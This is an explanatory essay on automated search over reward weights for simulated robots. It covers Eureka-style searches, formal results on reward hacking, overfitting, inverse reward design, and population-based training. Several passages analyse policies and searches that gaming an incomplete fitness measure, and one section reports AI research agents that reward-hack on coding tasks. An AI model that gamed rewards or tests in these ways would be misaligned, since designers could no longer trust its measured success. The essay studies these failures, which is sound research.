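# Automated search over reward terms and their weights in simulated robot learning

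## Rewards as weighted sums, and what it means to search over them

Automated reward search uses an optimization procedure to set the reward from which a simulated robot learns. Most practitioners set it by hand, changing a number in the reward, retraining the robot and watching what it does. Automated methods include evolutionary search and population-based training, which keep a pool of candidates and vary the better ones, and Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new trial using a statistical model fitted to earlier results. Since 2023 researchers have also used language models to write the reward as code. All these methods need a second measure to tell a good reward from a bad one, and much of the difficulty is in finding a suitable measure.

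The setting is reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning by trial and error. At each control step, fifty times a second for a typical walking robot, a neural network reads the robot's sensors and puts out target positions for the joints. This network is the policy. The simulator then advances the physics, and a reward function turns the result into a single number, r. Training adjusts the policy to maximize its expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

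return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and fifty steps a second, a reward two seconds away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

The usual learning algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It alternates between collecting data with the current policy and using those data to improve the policy over several rounds. A clipping rule removes the incentive to make any action much more or less likely in a single update, which keeps one batch of data from ruining the policy.

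### A reward with twelve terms

A designer rarely wants only one thing from a robot. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), on teaching a small four-legged robot called Minitaur to run, used a reward with two parts: the distance covered in a step, minus w times the energy spent, with w = 0.008. The general form is a weighted sum,

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each rᵢ is a reward term and each wᵢ its term weight. Minitaur learned well over a wide range of w, so the researchers never tuned it. Longer sums are less forgiving.

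Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, print a human-written reward for a quadruped that has to run forward at a commanded speed. It comes from Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, who trained the MIT Mini Cheetah, a robot of nine kilograms with twelve motors. It has twelve terms:

| Reward term | What it measures at each step | Weight |
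|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | exp(−(v − v*)²/0.25) | 0.02 |
| Turning rate | the same formula for rotation about the vertical axis | 0.01 |
| Vertical velocity | squared | −0.04 |
| Roll and pitch velocity | squared | −0.001 |
| Body height | squared distance from the target height | −0.6 |
| Body orientation | squared tilt | −0.1 |
| Collision | 1 if a collision occurs | −0.02 |
| Joint limits | how far a joint goes past its limit | −0.2 |
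| Torque | sum of squared motor torques | −0.000002 |
| Joint acceleration | sum of squares | −0.000000005 |
| Action rate | squared change from one action to the next | −0.0002 |
| Foot air time | time a foot spent in the air before landing | 0.02 |

The forward-speed term defines the main task, which is to match a commanded speed. Here v is the robot's speed and v* the commanded speed, in metres per second. The robot receives 0.02 per step when it moves at exactly the commanded speed, 0.0074 when it is half a metre per second too slow, and less than 0.0004 when it is a full metre per second too slow. The body-height term subtracts 0.006 if the body hangs ten centimetres too low. If all twelve motors pulled at the Mini Cheetah's limit of 17 newton-metres, the torque term would subtract about 0.007. If all twelve joints accelerated at 300 radians per second squared, the acceleration term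 would subtract about 0.005. The action-rate term penalizes trembling, and the air-time term rewards longer steps. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, included a similar air-time term in their nine-term reward partly because it made the gait look better.

The largest weight in the table is 120 million times the smallest, yet the three penalties just worked out are nearly the same size, because the weights compensate for differences in units. Squared joint accelerations run into the hundreds of thousands, while a squared height error in metres is a small fraction of one. A weight is therefore a poor guide to how much its term matters. It is also easy to get badly wrong. With a torque weight of 0.6, the robot would do best by going limp. When Ma and colleagues asked a language model for a reward for balancing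 on a yoga ball, they warned in the prompt that torque values would be large and suggested a scale near 0.00001.

Rewards of this kind remain in use. *CARO* (2026), on quadrupeds that stay upright under unexpected contact, lists the same twelve terms and two more. When the older weights are divided by the 0.02-second control step to make them comparable, nine of the twelve match the newer ones exactly. In the newer reward, the height weight is smaller by a factor of thirty, the orientation weight by a factor of twenty-five and the torque weight by a factor of ten. This suggests that researchers inherit most weights and retune only a few.

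### Why the list of terms grows

Margolis and colleagues added two of those three retuned terms, the penalties on body height and orientation, after they found that their robot tended to sink its body at high speed and lean into its heading. A crouching, leaning run could track the commanded velocity, so the reward was high, but the designers did not want the robot to run that way. This is gaming by the policy, which means earning high reward through behavior the designer did not want. It requires no intention from the network, because training favors whatever behavior scores well, and a policy can score well on a sum of a dozen measurements without moving well.

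Changing the weights of existing terms can also work. Rudin and colleagues saw policies that trotted with one leg dragging or with the body too high or too low, and they removed these faults by tuning the weights. But each fix can cause other problems. A penalty has to be heavy enough to remove the fault without making the robot overly cautious.

Only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best, so the twelve-term reward leaves eleven numbers to choose. Five values for each would give about 49 million combinations. At four minutes of training per combination, trying them one after another would take about 370 years. Any practical method has to try a tiny fraction of the combinations and choose them well.

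### How simulation became cheap enough

Training in four minutes has only recently become possible. Older set-ups ran the physics on ordinary processors and the neural network on a graphics processor, and spent much of their time copying data between the two. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) presented a simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA that keeps the physics, the reward calculation and the learning on one graphics processor. Tens of thousands of copies of a robot can then practise at once, and training runs 100 to 1,000 times faster than in the older set-ups. A policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, took under two minutes to train. OpenAI had needed 30 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors to train a robot hand to turn a cube. The new simulator reached similar performance in about an hour on a single graphics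 processor.

Margolis and colleagues ran 4,000 simulated robots at once for a total of 400 million steps, equal to 92 days of experience, in under three hours on one consumer graphics card.

The time saved matters most to anyone who must train many policies. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues use a language model to write the rewards. One run of their search tries eighty candidates, and they chose Isaac Gym for its speed. Rudin and colleagues report that an earlier quadruped policy that could cross rough ground took twelve hours to train, while theirs took under twenty minutes. Training eighty such policies in sequence would take forty days at the earlier speed and a little over a day at theirs. Their paper lists automatic tuning among the things that such speed makes possible. According to *UniLab* (2026), simulation of this kind has since become standard practice, with successors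 such as Isaac Lab, MuJoCo Playground and Genesis. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports that complex controllers can be trained in minutes on consumer hardware.

### The inner loop and the outer search

Reward search puts one optimization inside another. The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning: it trains a policy under one fixed reward. The outer search works on the rewards themselves. Each complete reward function that it tries, terms and weights together, is a candidate reward. To rank the candidates it needs a fitness function, F, which takes a finished policy and returns a number. The procedure, in the form that Eureka and DrEureka share, runs as follows:

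1. The outer search proposes a batch of candidate rewards.
2. For each candidate, the inner loop trains a policy in simulation, usually with PPO.
3. The program runs each finished policy and computes its fitness F.
4. The outer search keeps the candidate with the highest F, and feeds the scores, often with statistics from training, into its next proposals.
5. After a set number of rounds, the search returns the best candidate it has found, along with the policy.

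The search is for the reward R that maximizes the expected value of F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm A produces under R. We take the expected value because training is partly random, so the same reward can yield a good policy on one run and a poor one on the next.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such methods, describes in detail one round in which a simulated arm had to press a button. A language model wrote eight rewards, and PPO trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89 percent of attempts, and the worst never did. The search kept the reward that produced the best policy, and the model revised it using a record of how each term had changed during training.

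A robot could learn some tasks directly from the fitness function F, but F only has to score the finished policy, while a reward has to guide an untrained policy at every step. For a robot that must lift a cube and hold it for two seconds, F might be the share of successful attempts, so eight successes in ten give F = 0.8. An untrained arm almost never succeeds, and a score that stays at zero gives the learning algorithm no information about which actions bring the arm closer to success. Reward terms for reaching, touching and lifting the cube provide that information.

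The fitness function F can be simple. In the yoga-ball task of Ma and colleagues, F adds 1 for every step until the episode ends, so it measures how long the robot stays up. For forward running, F is the unweighted forward-speed term of the twelve-term reward, summed over the episode.

### What the search may change

The narrowest kind of search changes only the weights. For example, a person might choose twelve reward terms, including torque and body height, and the search would then set a weight for each.

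A wider search can also change the shape of a term. The constant 0.25 in the forward-speed formula sets how quickly the reward falls as the robot's speed gets further from the target. With a command of 2 metres per second, a robot standing still earns about a ten-millionth of the maximum, and a slight shuffle forward hardly changes that. Eureka's reward for the same task uses 2 in place of 0.25, so a motionless robot earns 13.5 percent of the maximum and gains visibly from its first steps. Changing the term's weight would not have the same effect. The human-written reward depends on a curriculum that starts with slow commands and raises the speed as the robot improves.

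At its widest, the search may rewrite the whole program: add terms, drop them, or combine them in some way other than addition. The final reward that DrEureka produced for running multiplies five factors, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. The joint-limit factor is 1 when every joint is within its range and 0 otherwise, so a single violation wipes out the reward for that step. In the twelve-term sum, by contrast, a fast robot can pay for a small violation out of its speed reward. The other four factors are exponentials, and their product equals

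exp(−(speed error + 5 × height error + 5 × tilt + 0.1 × change in action))

which is a weighted sum again, moved inside an exponential. The weights 1, 5, 5 and 0.1 still have to come from somewhere.

Choosing the weights remains central even when the search is free to rewrite the reward program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that most rewards that language models write are weighted sums, and that later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients.

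### From the policy to the search

The fitness function for running contains one of the twelve terms. The other eleven, including the two penalties that Margolis and colleagues added to stop the crouching and leaning, are not counted in the ranking. Suppose a search compares the human-written reward with a copy in which the torque weight is zero. A policy trained on the copy is not penalized for using more torque. If more torque holds the speed a little closer to the command, the copy gets the higher F, and the search discards a penalty that the designer included on purpose.

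Ma and colleagues describe this danger in *DrEureka*. They write that a policy can often raise its score in simulation by over-exerting the motors or moving unnaturally, which steers the search toward rewards without safety terms. They addressed this by prompting the language model for safe and smooth behavior, and left the fitness function for running unchanged.

Because F picks the reward, the outer search can choose one whose policy has high fitness but behaves in a way the designer did not want. This report calls that gaming by the search. It is hard to tell from the set-up alone how often this will happen. Some penalties make learning easier, and the search may keep them for that reason. The outer search also evaluates F perhaps eighty times, while the inner loop takes hundreds of millions of steps, so the outer search has far fewer chances to find a loophole. The obvious fix is to add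 torque and posture to F, but that turns F into a weighted sum as well, and a person then has to choose its weights by hand.

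## Formal arguments about what a reward search optimizes and how it can fail

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that training directly on the fitness function F can give a worse result than searching for a reward, even when F is exactly right. They were studying animal motivation. Evolution favors animals that reproduce, yet animals also explore and play, and they wanted to know why a learner should find such things rewarding.

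### The reward design problem

Their problem, which later papers call the reward design problem, is to find the reward R that maximizes the expected value of F(A(R)). It takes as given a world model (for a robot, the simulator without its reward), a reward space (every reward the search may try), a learner A and the function F. Ma and colleagues adopted this definition for Eureka and added that the search can access F only through the scores it gives policies. The definition does not require the winning reward to resemble F.

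The first example is an animal on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, F, goes up by one for every time step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to F, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which gave a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let the animal learn for 75,000 steps under each. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward, including the best overall, penalized thirst as well as hunger. Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and some rewards made drinking so attractive that the animal ate too little.

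*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, came closer to tuning term weights. In their experiment, a bird hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors and can see a worm only when standing on it. After the bird eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. F is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The reward is a weighted sum of a term for eating and a term for taking an action that the bird has not recently taken in that spot.

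| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F used as the reward | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| No reward, random moves | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found by search | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that trained on F did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned with a learned model of its world, and the model predicted food wherever the bird had found food before, so the bird got stuck. With the novelty term, the bird kept moving from corridor to corridor.

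If the reward space includes F itself as a reward, the best reward in the space does at least as well as F. This guarantee applies only to the best reward, and a search that tries eighty candidates may miss that reward.

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, showed that training on a reward other than F helps only when the learner has limits, such as a short planning horizon or too little time, and that the best reward depends on those limits. A learner with unlimited computation and experience would already get the highest possible F by training on F. In one of Sorg's experiments, an agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or learn the longer routine of carrying a worm to a pond and eating a fish, worth 1. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for each lifetime. For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the best rewards produced agents that ate worms, and from 26,000 steps on,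 they produced agents that fished.

For robots, this means the weights a search finds partly reflect the learner's weaknesses. Weights that suit PPO with a four-minute budget may be wrong for PPO with a one-hour budget, even when the robot, the task and F are the same.

### When F leaves out a cost

The results so far assume that F is correct. Sorg explicitly assumes that the designer understands his or her own preferences, and gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. A designer penalizes a self-driving car for crashing and rewards it for arriving, and the car drives on the shoulder because the reward doesn't penalize doing so.

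A small calculation shows what a search does with an incomplete F. Suppose a policy chooses a speed v to maximize

v − w·v²

where w is the term weight on a cost, such as energy, that grows with the square of speed. Setting the derivative 1 − 2wv to zero gives v = 1/(2w). Suppose also that the designer's true value is v − 0.25v², that F counts only speed, and that the search may set w anywhere from 0.1 to 1.

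| Weight w | Speed chosen, which is also F | Reward the policy earns | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 0.125 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

The search picks w = 0.1 because that weight gives the highest speed. By the designer's standard, it is the worst weight in the range, and the result is worse than standing still. The search cut the penalty as far as it could because F did not count the cost. The policy did not game its reward. It found the speed that maximizes its reward at every weight, so a better learning algorithm would change nothing. If the range had gone down to 0.05, the speed would have been 10 and the true value −15, so giving the search a wider range would have made the result worse.

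The search is gaming F when it selects reward R′ over reward R because F(A(R′)) is higher than F(A(R)), even though V(A(R′)) is lower than V(A(R)), where V is the designer's true value.

Ranking candidates by the reward they earn instead of by F would not help. That reward (third column) is also highest at w = 0.1, because a smaller penalty inflates the total. Rewards computed with different weights are not directly comparable, so the search needs a common measure to compare candidates.

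Adding the missing penalty to F, so that F = v − 0.25v², corrects the search's choice. It picks w = 0.25, the robot runs at speed 2, and the true value is 1. More generally, with F = v − c·v² the search picks w = c, so any error in c changes the robot's speed. Small errors reduce the true value only slightly. If the designer sets c at 0.2, the true value is still 0.94. If c is 0.125, half what it should be, the true value falls to 0.

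The drawback of this repair is that a designer who knows that c is 0.25 could have written 0.25 into the reward and skipped the search. The search is useful only where the learner's limits make the best training weight differ from the true one, as they did for the bird. For a walking robot, it is likely both that PPO needs help to learn and that nobody has written down everything that matters about the gait.

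### How much F can safely leave out

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when an incomplete measure can mislead an optimizer. They call two measures J₁ and J₂ hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two measures are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie under either measure does not make them hackable. Gaming by the search is possible only if F and V are hackable on the policies that the candidate rewards produce.

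Their introductory example is a robot that can clean any of three rooms, which its owner values equally. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the reward ties some outcomes that the owner ranks differently, but it never reverses the owner's ranking. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the reward does reverse the ranking, because it places cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, omitting terms from a reward is harmless if their combined value does not exceed that of any single term kept.

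The fitness function for running, which includes only forward speed, fails this test. Speed varies continuously, so even a tiny gain in speed outweighs any loss in what F leaves out.

The main theorem covers all policies, including those that choose among actions at random. If two measures never rank two of these policies in opposite orders, they must rank every policy identically, unless one of the measures is constant. This follows because expected return is linear, so a policy that mixes two behaviors earns the weighted average of their scores. In the speed example, F = v ranks steady runs between speeds of 0 and 2 correctly, since faster is always better for the designer in that range, but mixing speeds creates a reversal. A robot that stands still half the time and runs at 2 the other half has an average speed of 1, so it gets a higher F than a steady run at 0.9, but its true value is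 0.5 and the steady run's is 0.7.

An outer search, however, compares only a finite list of policies, perhaps eighty, and Skalse and colleagues proved a more hopeful result for finite lists. If the policies on the list do not all behave alike, some measure exists that differs from the true measure, is not constant, and never ranks two policies in the opposite order to it. F = v is such a measure for the policies from weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, since it puts all three in the right order, but it no longer qualifies once the policy from w = 0.1 is added. Nobody knows beforehand which policies a search will produce. The theorem also shows only that a safe incomplete measure exists, not that a designer's chosen F is safe.

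The definition is strict, and Skalse and colleagues say themselves that it is arguably too strict. Two measures are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny or no search would ever reach those policies. *Hackable* therefore means only that gaming is possible, and experiments are needed to find out how often it happens. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test, which counts reward hacking only when the optimized policy does worse by the true measure than some baseline policy. If the baseline is standing still, w = 0.1 counts as hacking but w = 0.15 does not, although its true value of 0.56 is little more than half of the best achievable value. How much gaming an experiment reports will depend on which standard it uses.

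### Luck among many candidates

A search can also fail when F is complete. A mediocre reward sometimes produces an excellent policy by chance, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring reward tends to select such cases. The search then overfits, choosing a reward that scores well only by luck, or only with one random seed, learning algorithm or simulator.

Suppose that eighty candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by standard normal noise. The highest score will average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear far above average even though it is no better than the rest.

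Now suppose that the candidates also differ in true quality, and that quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the winner's score averages 2.43 × 1.41, or about 3.4. Because quality and noise contribute equally to the spread, on average half of that score comes from noise, and the winner's true quality averages about 1.7. The search has still found a good reward, but a second training run should be expected to score only about half as high.

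Repeating runs during the search makes the scores more accurate but doesn't necessarily find better rewards. Eighty runs could instead test twenty candidates four times each. The winner's average score would then be about 2.1 and its true quality about 1.7. That quality is practically the same as before, but the score overstates it much less.

Real searches are more complicated than this. Eureka proposes its eighty candidates in five rounds of sixteen, and each round revises the previous round's winner, so one lucky score can influence later rounds. For the final comparison, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies under each finished reward and averaged their scores, which removes most of the search's luck from the result. Taking each policy's score from the best of ten checkpoints still introduced a small selection effect. The final comparison also still used F, the same measure the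 search used.

Fresh training runs correct overfitting to a seed because they draw the noise again while keeping the reward fixed. For the same reason, they cannot correct gaming by the search. The policy at w = 0.1 runs at speed 5 and has F = 5 on every seed, so more runs would only confirm the wrong choice. To catch gaming, the designer needs a held-out measure, such as energy use or the opinion of someone who watches the robot.

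*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested the same searched reward with new seeds and in a changed environment. It used small grid-world puzzles with keys and doors, so the results apply to robots only by analogy. The search set twelve numbers that controlled the bonuses for four events, such as picking up an object or opening a door. F was the success rate averaged over training, on two puzzles with three seeds each. One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples candidates around a moving center and adjusts their spread based on which ones worked. Another drew candidates at random. Each search tried 120 candidates.

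The three best CMA-ES rewards scored 0.71, 0.69 and 0.68 in the search, but only 0.59, 0.60 and 0.50 on ten fresh seeds per puzzle. The three best random candidates rose from 0.51–0.61 to 0.62–0.63, so each scored higher than every CMA-ES finalist. The falls fit the arithmetic above, but the rises do not, because selection by luck should lower both groups' scores on fresh seeds. The fresh seeds may have differed in difficulty, a possibility Metoyer mentions but did not test.

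Metoyer then added an action that resets the agent's needs and so gives it the remaining bonus at once. On one puzzle, the score of the reward CMA-ES had chosen fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of a learner with no bonuses. Testing on new seeds had not revealed this problem, since all twenty new runs without the action solved the puzzle. The search had overfitted to its environment, and the policy gamed the reward once the environment changed. Metoyer concludes that a search can select only against failures that its environment contains. By the same logic, if a simulator's motors never overheat, preventing overheating cannot be a reason for the search to keep a torque penalty.

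### Does automation only move the gaming?

The argument that it does can be set out in five steps:

1. Designers add reward terms because policies exploit whatever a short reward leaves out.
2. An outer search ranks candidate rewards by F.
3. F also leaves out things that the designer cares about.
4. The search is strong enough to find rewards that raise F at the expense of those things.
5. So the search will treat F as the policy treated the short reward.

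The first two steps describe the procedure and are hard to dispute. The main disagreement is over the third, which has three replies.

The fitness function F may be easier to state than a reward. This seems right for tasks with a clear end state, such as lifting a cube, but less so for walking, where much of what designers want is about how the robot moves. REvolve, a reward search that relies on human preferences, starts from the objection that a good F is as hard to write as a good reward.

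Another reply is that F need not be something a robot could learn from. *R²E* (2026) uses a language model to generate the rewards and uses the task measure only to select among them, so the inner loop never optimizes that measure directly. F could therefore be a slow measurement on a real machine or a person's verdict, provided the search needs only a few such evaluations. This considerably wider choice does not make F complete, since a sparse F can leave out just as much as a dense one.

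The last reply is that F can score whole behaviors. Most reward terms score a single instant, from which a limp is hard to recognize. A measure computed over a full episode can compare the left legs with the right, and a designer can inspect a few finished policies but not hundreds of millions of training steps. This helps only if the evaluation tests for the fault. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that even reference rewards, which experts wrote for benchmarks, can give high scores to gaits that no one would call walking.

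On the fourth step, the speed example suggests that a small number of evaluations offers only limited protection. The loophole is easy to find because any search that tries a smaller penalty gets a higher F, and after a few steps in that direction the penalty is almost gone. DrEureka describes the same effect when it notes that simulation scores favor rewards without safety terms. Running few trials protects against strange exploits, which take luck to find, much better than it protects against the removal of a term.

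The conclusion also leaves out a benefit of automation: a search rejects a candidate reward when a policy games it in a way that lowers F. For example, a robot arm that collects its bonus for touching the cube but never lifts it gets F = 0, so the search rejects its reward. Automation therefore removes gaming that lowers F but leaves open, or encourages, gaming that does not. The balance between these two effects depends on the task and on F, and cannot be derived from the argument's premises.

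One result from outside robotics goes against the conclusion. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrites the program around an AI agent and selects versions by a grade separate from the signal the agent optimizes. On held-out tasks in writing fast code for graphics processors, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55 percent for the first agent to 32 percent for a late one, compared with 39 percent for a version designed by people. The grade never measured hacking, so selection on an incomplete F reduced a fault that F did not include. The experiment covered 38 cases and does not show which rewrites were responsible, but it shows that the fifth step does not necessarily follow.

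### Chosen weights as evidence of intent

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider a limited designer, whereas the reward design problem assumes a limited learner and a correct F. Their designer writes a reward with particular training scenes in mind and forgets the rest. In their view, a robot should therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it.

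Their main assumption is that a designer is more likely to choose a reward the better the behavior it produces in the training environment, judged by the true reward. For chosen weights w̃ and true weights w*,

P(w̃ given w*) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behavior that w̃ produces in training)

where a larger β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives a probability for each possible w*.

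The speed example can illustrate how much we can infer from a designer's choice of weight. Suppose a designer with β = 1 considered weights of 0.1, 0.25 and 1 and chose 0.25. If only speed mattered, the three options would be worth 5, 2 and 0.5, and the designer would choose 0.25 only about 5 percent of the time. If the true value were v − 0.25v², they would be worth −1.25, 1 and 0.44, and the designer would choose 0.25 about 60 percent of the time. The choice therefore raises the odds that the designer cares about the penalty on v² by a factor of nearly thirteen.

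Inverse reward design can also show when a weight gives no evidence of what the designer wants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Lavaland example, a designer sets weights for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The training map has no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behavior there. A robot that takes the reward literally drives through lava when it encounters some, while one that infers the designer's intent from the chosen weights and the training map treats the value of lava as unknown and cautiously plans a route around it.

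For reward search, this suggests that a hand-tuned reward is a good place to look for what F is missing. For example, Margolis and colleagues added penalties against crouching and leaning, and a search that ranks by speed alone ignores that information.

The exact calculation is difficult in practice because it requires the behavior that every alternative reward would have produced, which for a walking robot means a training run for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their approximations in grid worlds. Many weights are also inherited from earlier robots, so they may reflect what another designer wanted from a different machine. And the inference works only if a person chose the weights. If an automated search set w to 0.1 because F was speed, that value is good evidence about F but no evidence of how much the designer minds the cost.

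## Simulation experiments that evolve reward weights in a population

The searches described so far train each policy to the end under one reward and then score it. Population-based training changes the reward weights while the policies are still learning, so the whole search takes about as long as one training run if there is enough hardware to train all the policies in parallel. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to tune any setting a researcher would otherwise fix in advance, such as the learning rate. Reward weights are also settings of this kind. The main experiments with them date from 2018 to 2023, and the earliest used video games.

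### One round with four members

The method works as follows:

1. Start several policies in parallel. Each one, called a member, has its own network and its own settings.
2. Train every member by ordinary reinforcement learning for a while. Jaderberg and colleagues used intervals of 1 to 10 million steps.
3. Measure the fitness F of each member and rank them.
4. Overwrite each member in the bottom 20 percent with a copy of one from the top 20 percent, network and settings included.
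5. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random.
6. Continue training every member from where it stands, and repeat.

Suppose four simulated quadrupeds are learning to run. F is the distance in metres that each covers in ten seconds, and only w, the weight on an energy penalty, evolves.

| Member | w in round 1 | F after round 1 | w in round 2 | F after round 2 | w in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
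| A | 0.10 | 12 | 0.10 | 16 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 15 | 0.20 | 18 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.40 | 9 | 0.40 | 13 | 0.192 |
| D | 0.80 | 4 | 0.24 | 19 | 0.24 |

After round 1, B is first and D is last. The program gives D a copy of B's network and sets D's weight to 1.2 times B's, or 0.24. D therefore starts round 2 with a policy that already covers 15 metres. After round 2, D leads and C is last, so C receives D's network and a weight of 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192.

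The network that C now holds has trained under weights of 0.20 and 0.24, and now trains under 0.192. Population-based training thus produces a schedule of weights rather than a single setting. This can be an advantage, because a term that helps early in training may hold back a skilled policy. Jaderberg and colleagues used the method to tune learning settings in three-dimensional maze games. Agents that trained with the final settings from the start did worse than agents that followed the full schedule.

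Their toy example is closer to evolving reward weights. The true measure is F = 1.2 − (x² + y²), but each of two workers can only maximize 1.2 − (h₁x² + h₂y²). One worker has weights of 1 and 0, the other 0 and 1, and both start at x = y = 0.9. Left alone, each worker brings one coordinate to zero and leaves the other at 0.9, so F stops at about 0.4. The researchers then had the weaker worker copy the stronger one every four updates and slightly change the direction of its search. The pair reached the maximum of 1.2, and most of the improvement came from the copying.

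Population-based training returns a policy whose reward weights changed during training, so anyone who wants to train a second robot has to replay the schedule of weights or run the search again. Unlike a search over complete runs, it also copies networks that did well by luck, and training continues from those copies. The final policy is good, but its reward weights may not be the reason. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, found that copying the best networks improved results greatly even when they tuned no settings. A gain from population-based training is therefore not enough to show that the evolved weights are better than the original ones.

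### Greedy comparisons

A run may last billions of steps, but the method compares members of the population every few million, so it favors whatever improves results soon. The clearest demonstration is in photograph classification. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) used the method to set a network's learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Lowering the rate immediately improves accuracy, so the method lowered it almost from the start, although good schedules keep it high for much of the training. Networks trained on the resulting schedules averaged 71.7 percent accuracy, compared with 76.6 percent for a schedule tuned by hand.

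Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy was to judge part of the population by how fast its networks improve when they continue training with the settings of a greedier group, which raised accuracy to 76.5 percent. The method assumes that if two networks are equally good, the one improving faster will end up better, which Doulazmi and colleagues consider a strong assumption. They instead varied how often members are compared, dividing 32 members into four groups. The fastest group makes comparisons every million steps and the slowest every 50 million. A weak member of a fast group can copy both the network and the settings of a member of a slower group, but a weak member of a slower group can copy only the network from a faster one, so that greedy settings do not spread. On simulated bodies, including a humanoid, this gave better long-run results than ordinary population-based training, which can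 fall behind a plain random search over long runs. These experiments also tuned learning settings and did not change the reward.

Reward weights should have the same problem. A posture penalty might slow a robot for its first hundred million steps but let it run faster later, and a comparison every few million steps would select against the penalty.

An incomplete F adds to the problem because the weights can change quickly. In the earlier speed example, where F counts only speed, the member with the lowest weight wins each comparison once its policy has adapted. Multiplying the best weight, 0.25, by 0.8 four times lowers it to 0.102, almost the worst weight in that example. Multiplication never makes a weight exactly zero, so a penalty can stay on the list of terms long after it stops affecting behavior.

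### Games in which F is winning

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) evolved rewards for agents playing two-against-two capture the flag in a version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, so the researchers gave each of the 30 agents in the population its own weights on thirteen events, such as picking up the enemy's flag, tagging an opponent or letting the opponents score. The starting weights had random sizes between 0.1 and 10, and were positive for events that were good for the agent and negative for events that were bad for it.

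F was the probability of winning, which the program estimated from Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. The program periodically compared one agent with another. If the first agent's estimated chance of winning was below 70 percent, the losing agent received the better agent's network, reward weights and learning settings. Each inherited value then had a 5 percent chance of rising or falling by 20 percent, and the agent played a thousand games before it could change again.

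Early in training, the population had a large reward weight for picking up the enemy's flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Agents defended their own base more often toward the end, which is consistent with the heavier penalty.

One comparison isolates the effect of the evolved rewards. Two populations used the same simpler network and the same copying of settings, but one trained on the game's standard points and the other on evolved weights. The researchers then tested both at collecting flags on unfamiliar maps with no opponents, a task that was not part of F. Agents trained on standard points averaged 14 flags per match, and those trained on evolved weights averaged 23. This is good evidence that agents trained on evolved weights learned something more general than how to beat other members of their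 population. It is weaker evidence that evolved weights are better than hand-tuned ones, because the standard points come from a scoring system for human players and nobody had adjusted them for training.

Wins against the population also failed to reveal some of the agents' weaknesses. Two professional game testers practised for six hours on one complicated map, studied the agents' preferred routes, and then beat them consistently. When the map changed every game, the testers won only a quarter of the time.

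*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) moved the idea to a physics simulation of two-against-two soccer, in which each player was a sphere with two fixed arms. The reward had four terms: scoring, conceding, the player's speed toward the ball, and the ball's speed toward the opponents' goal. Wins and losses determined F. A member of the population of 32 became a candidate for replacement when its expected win rate against another member dropped below 47 percent.

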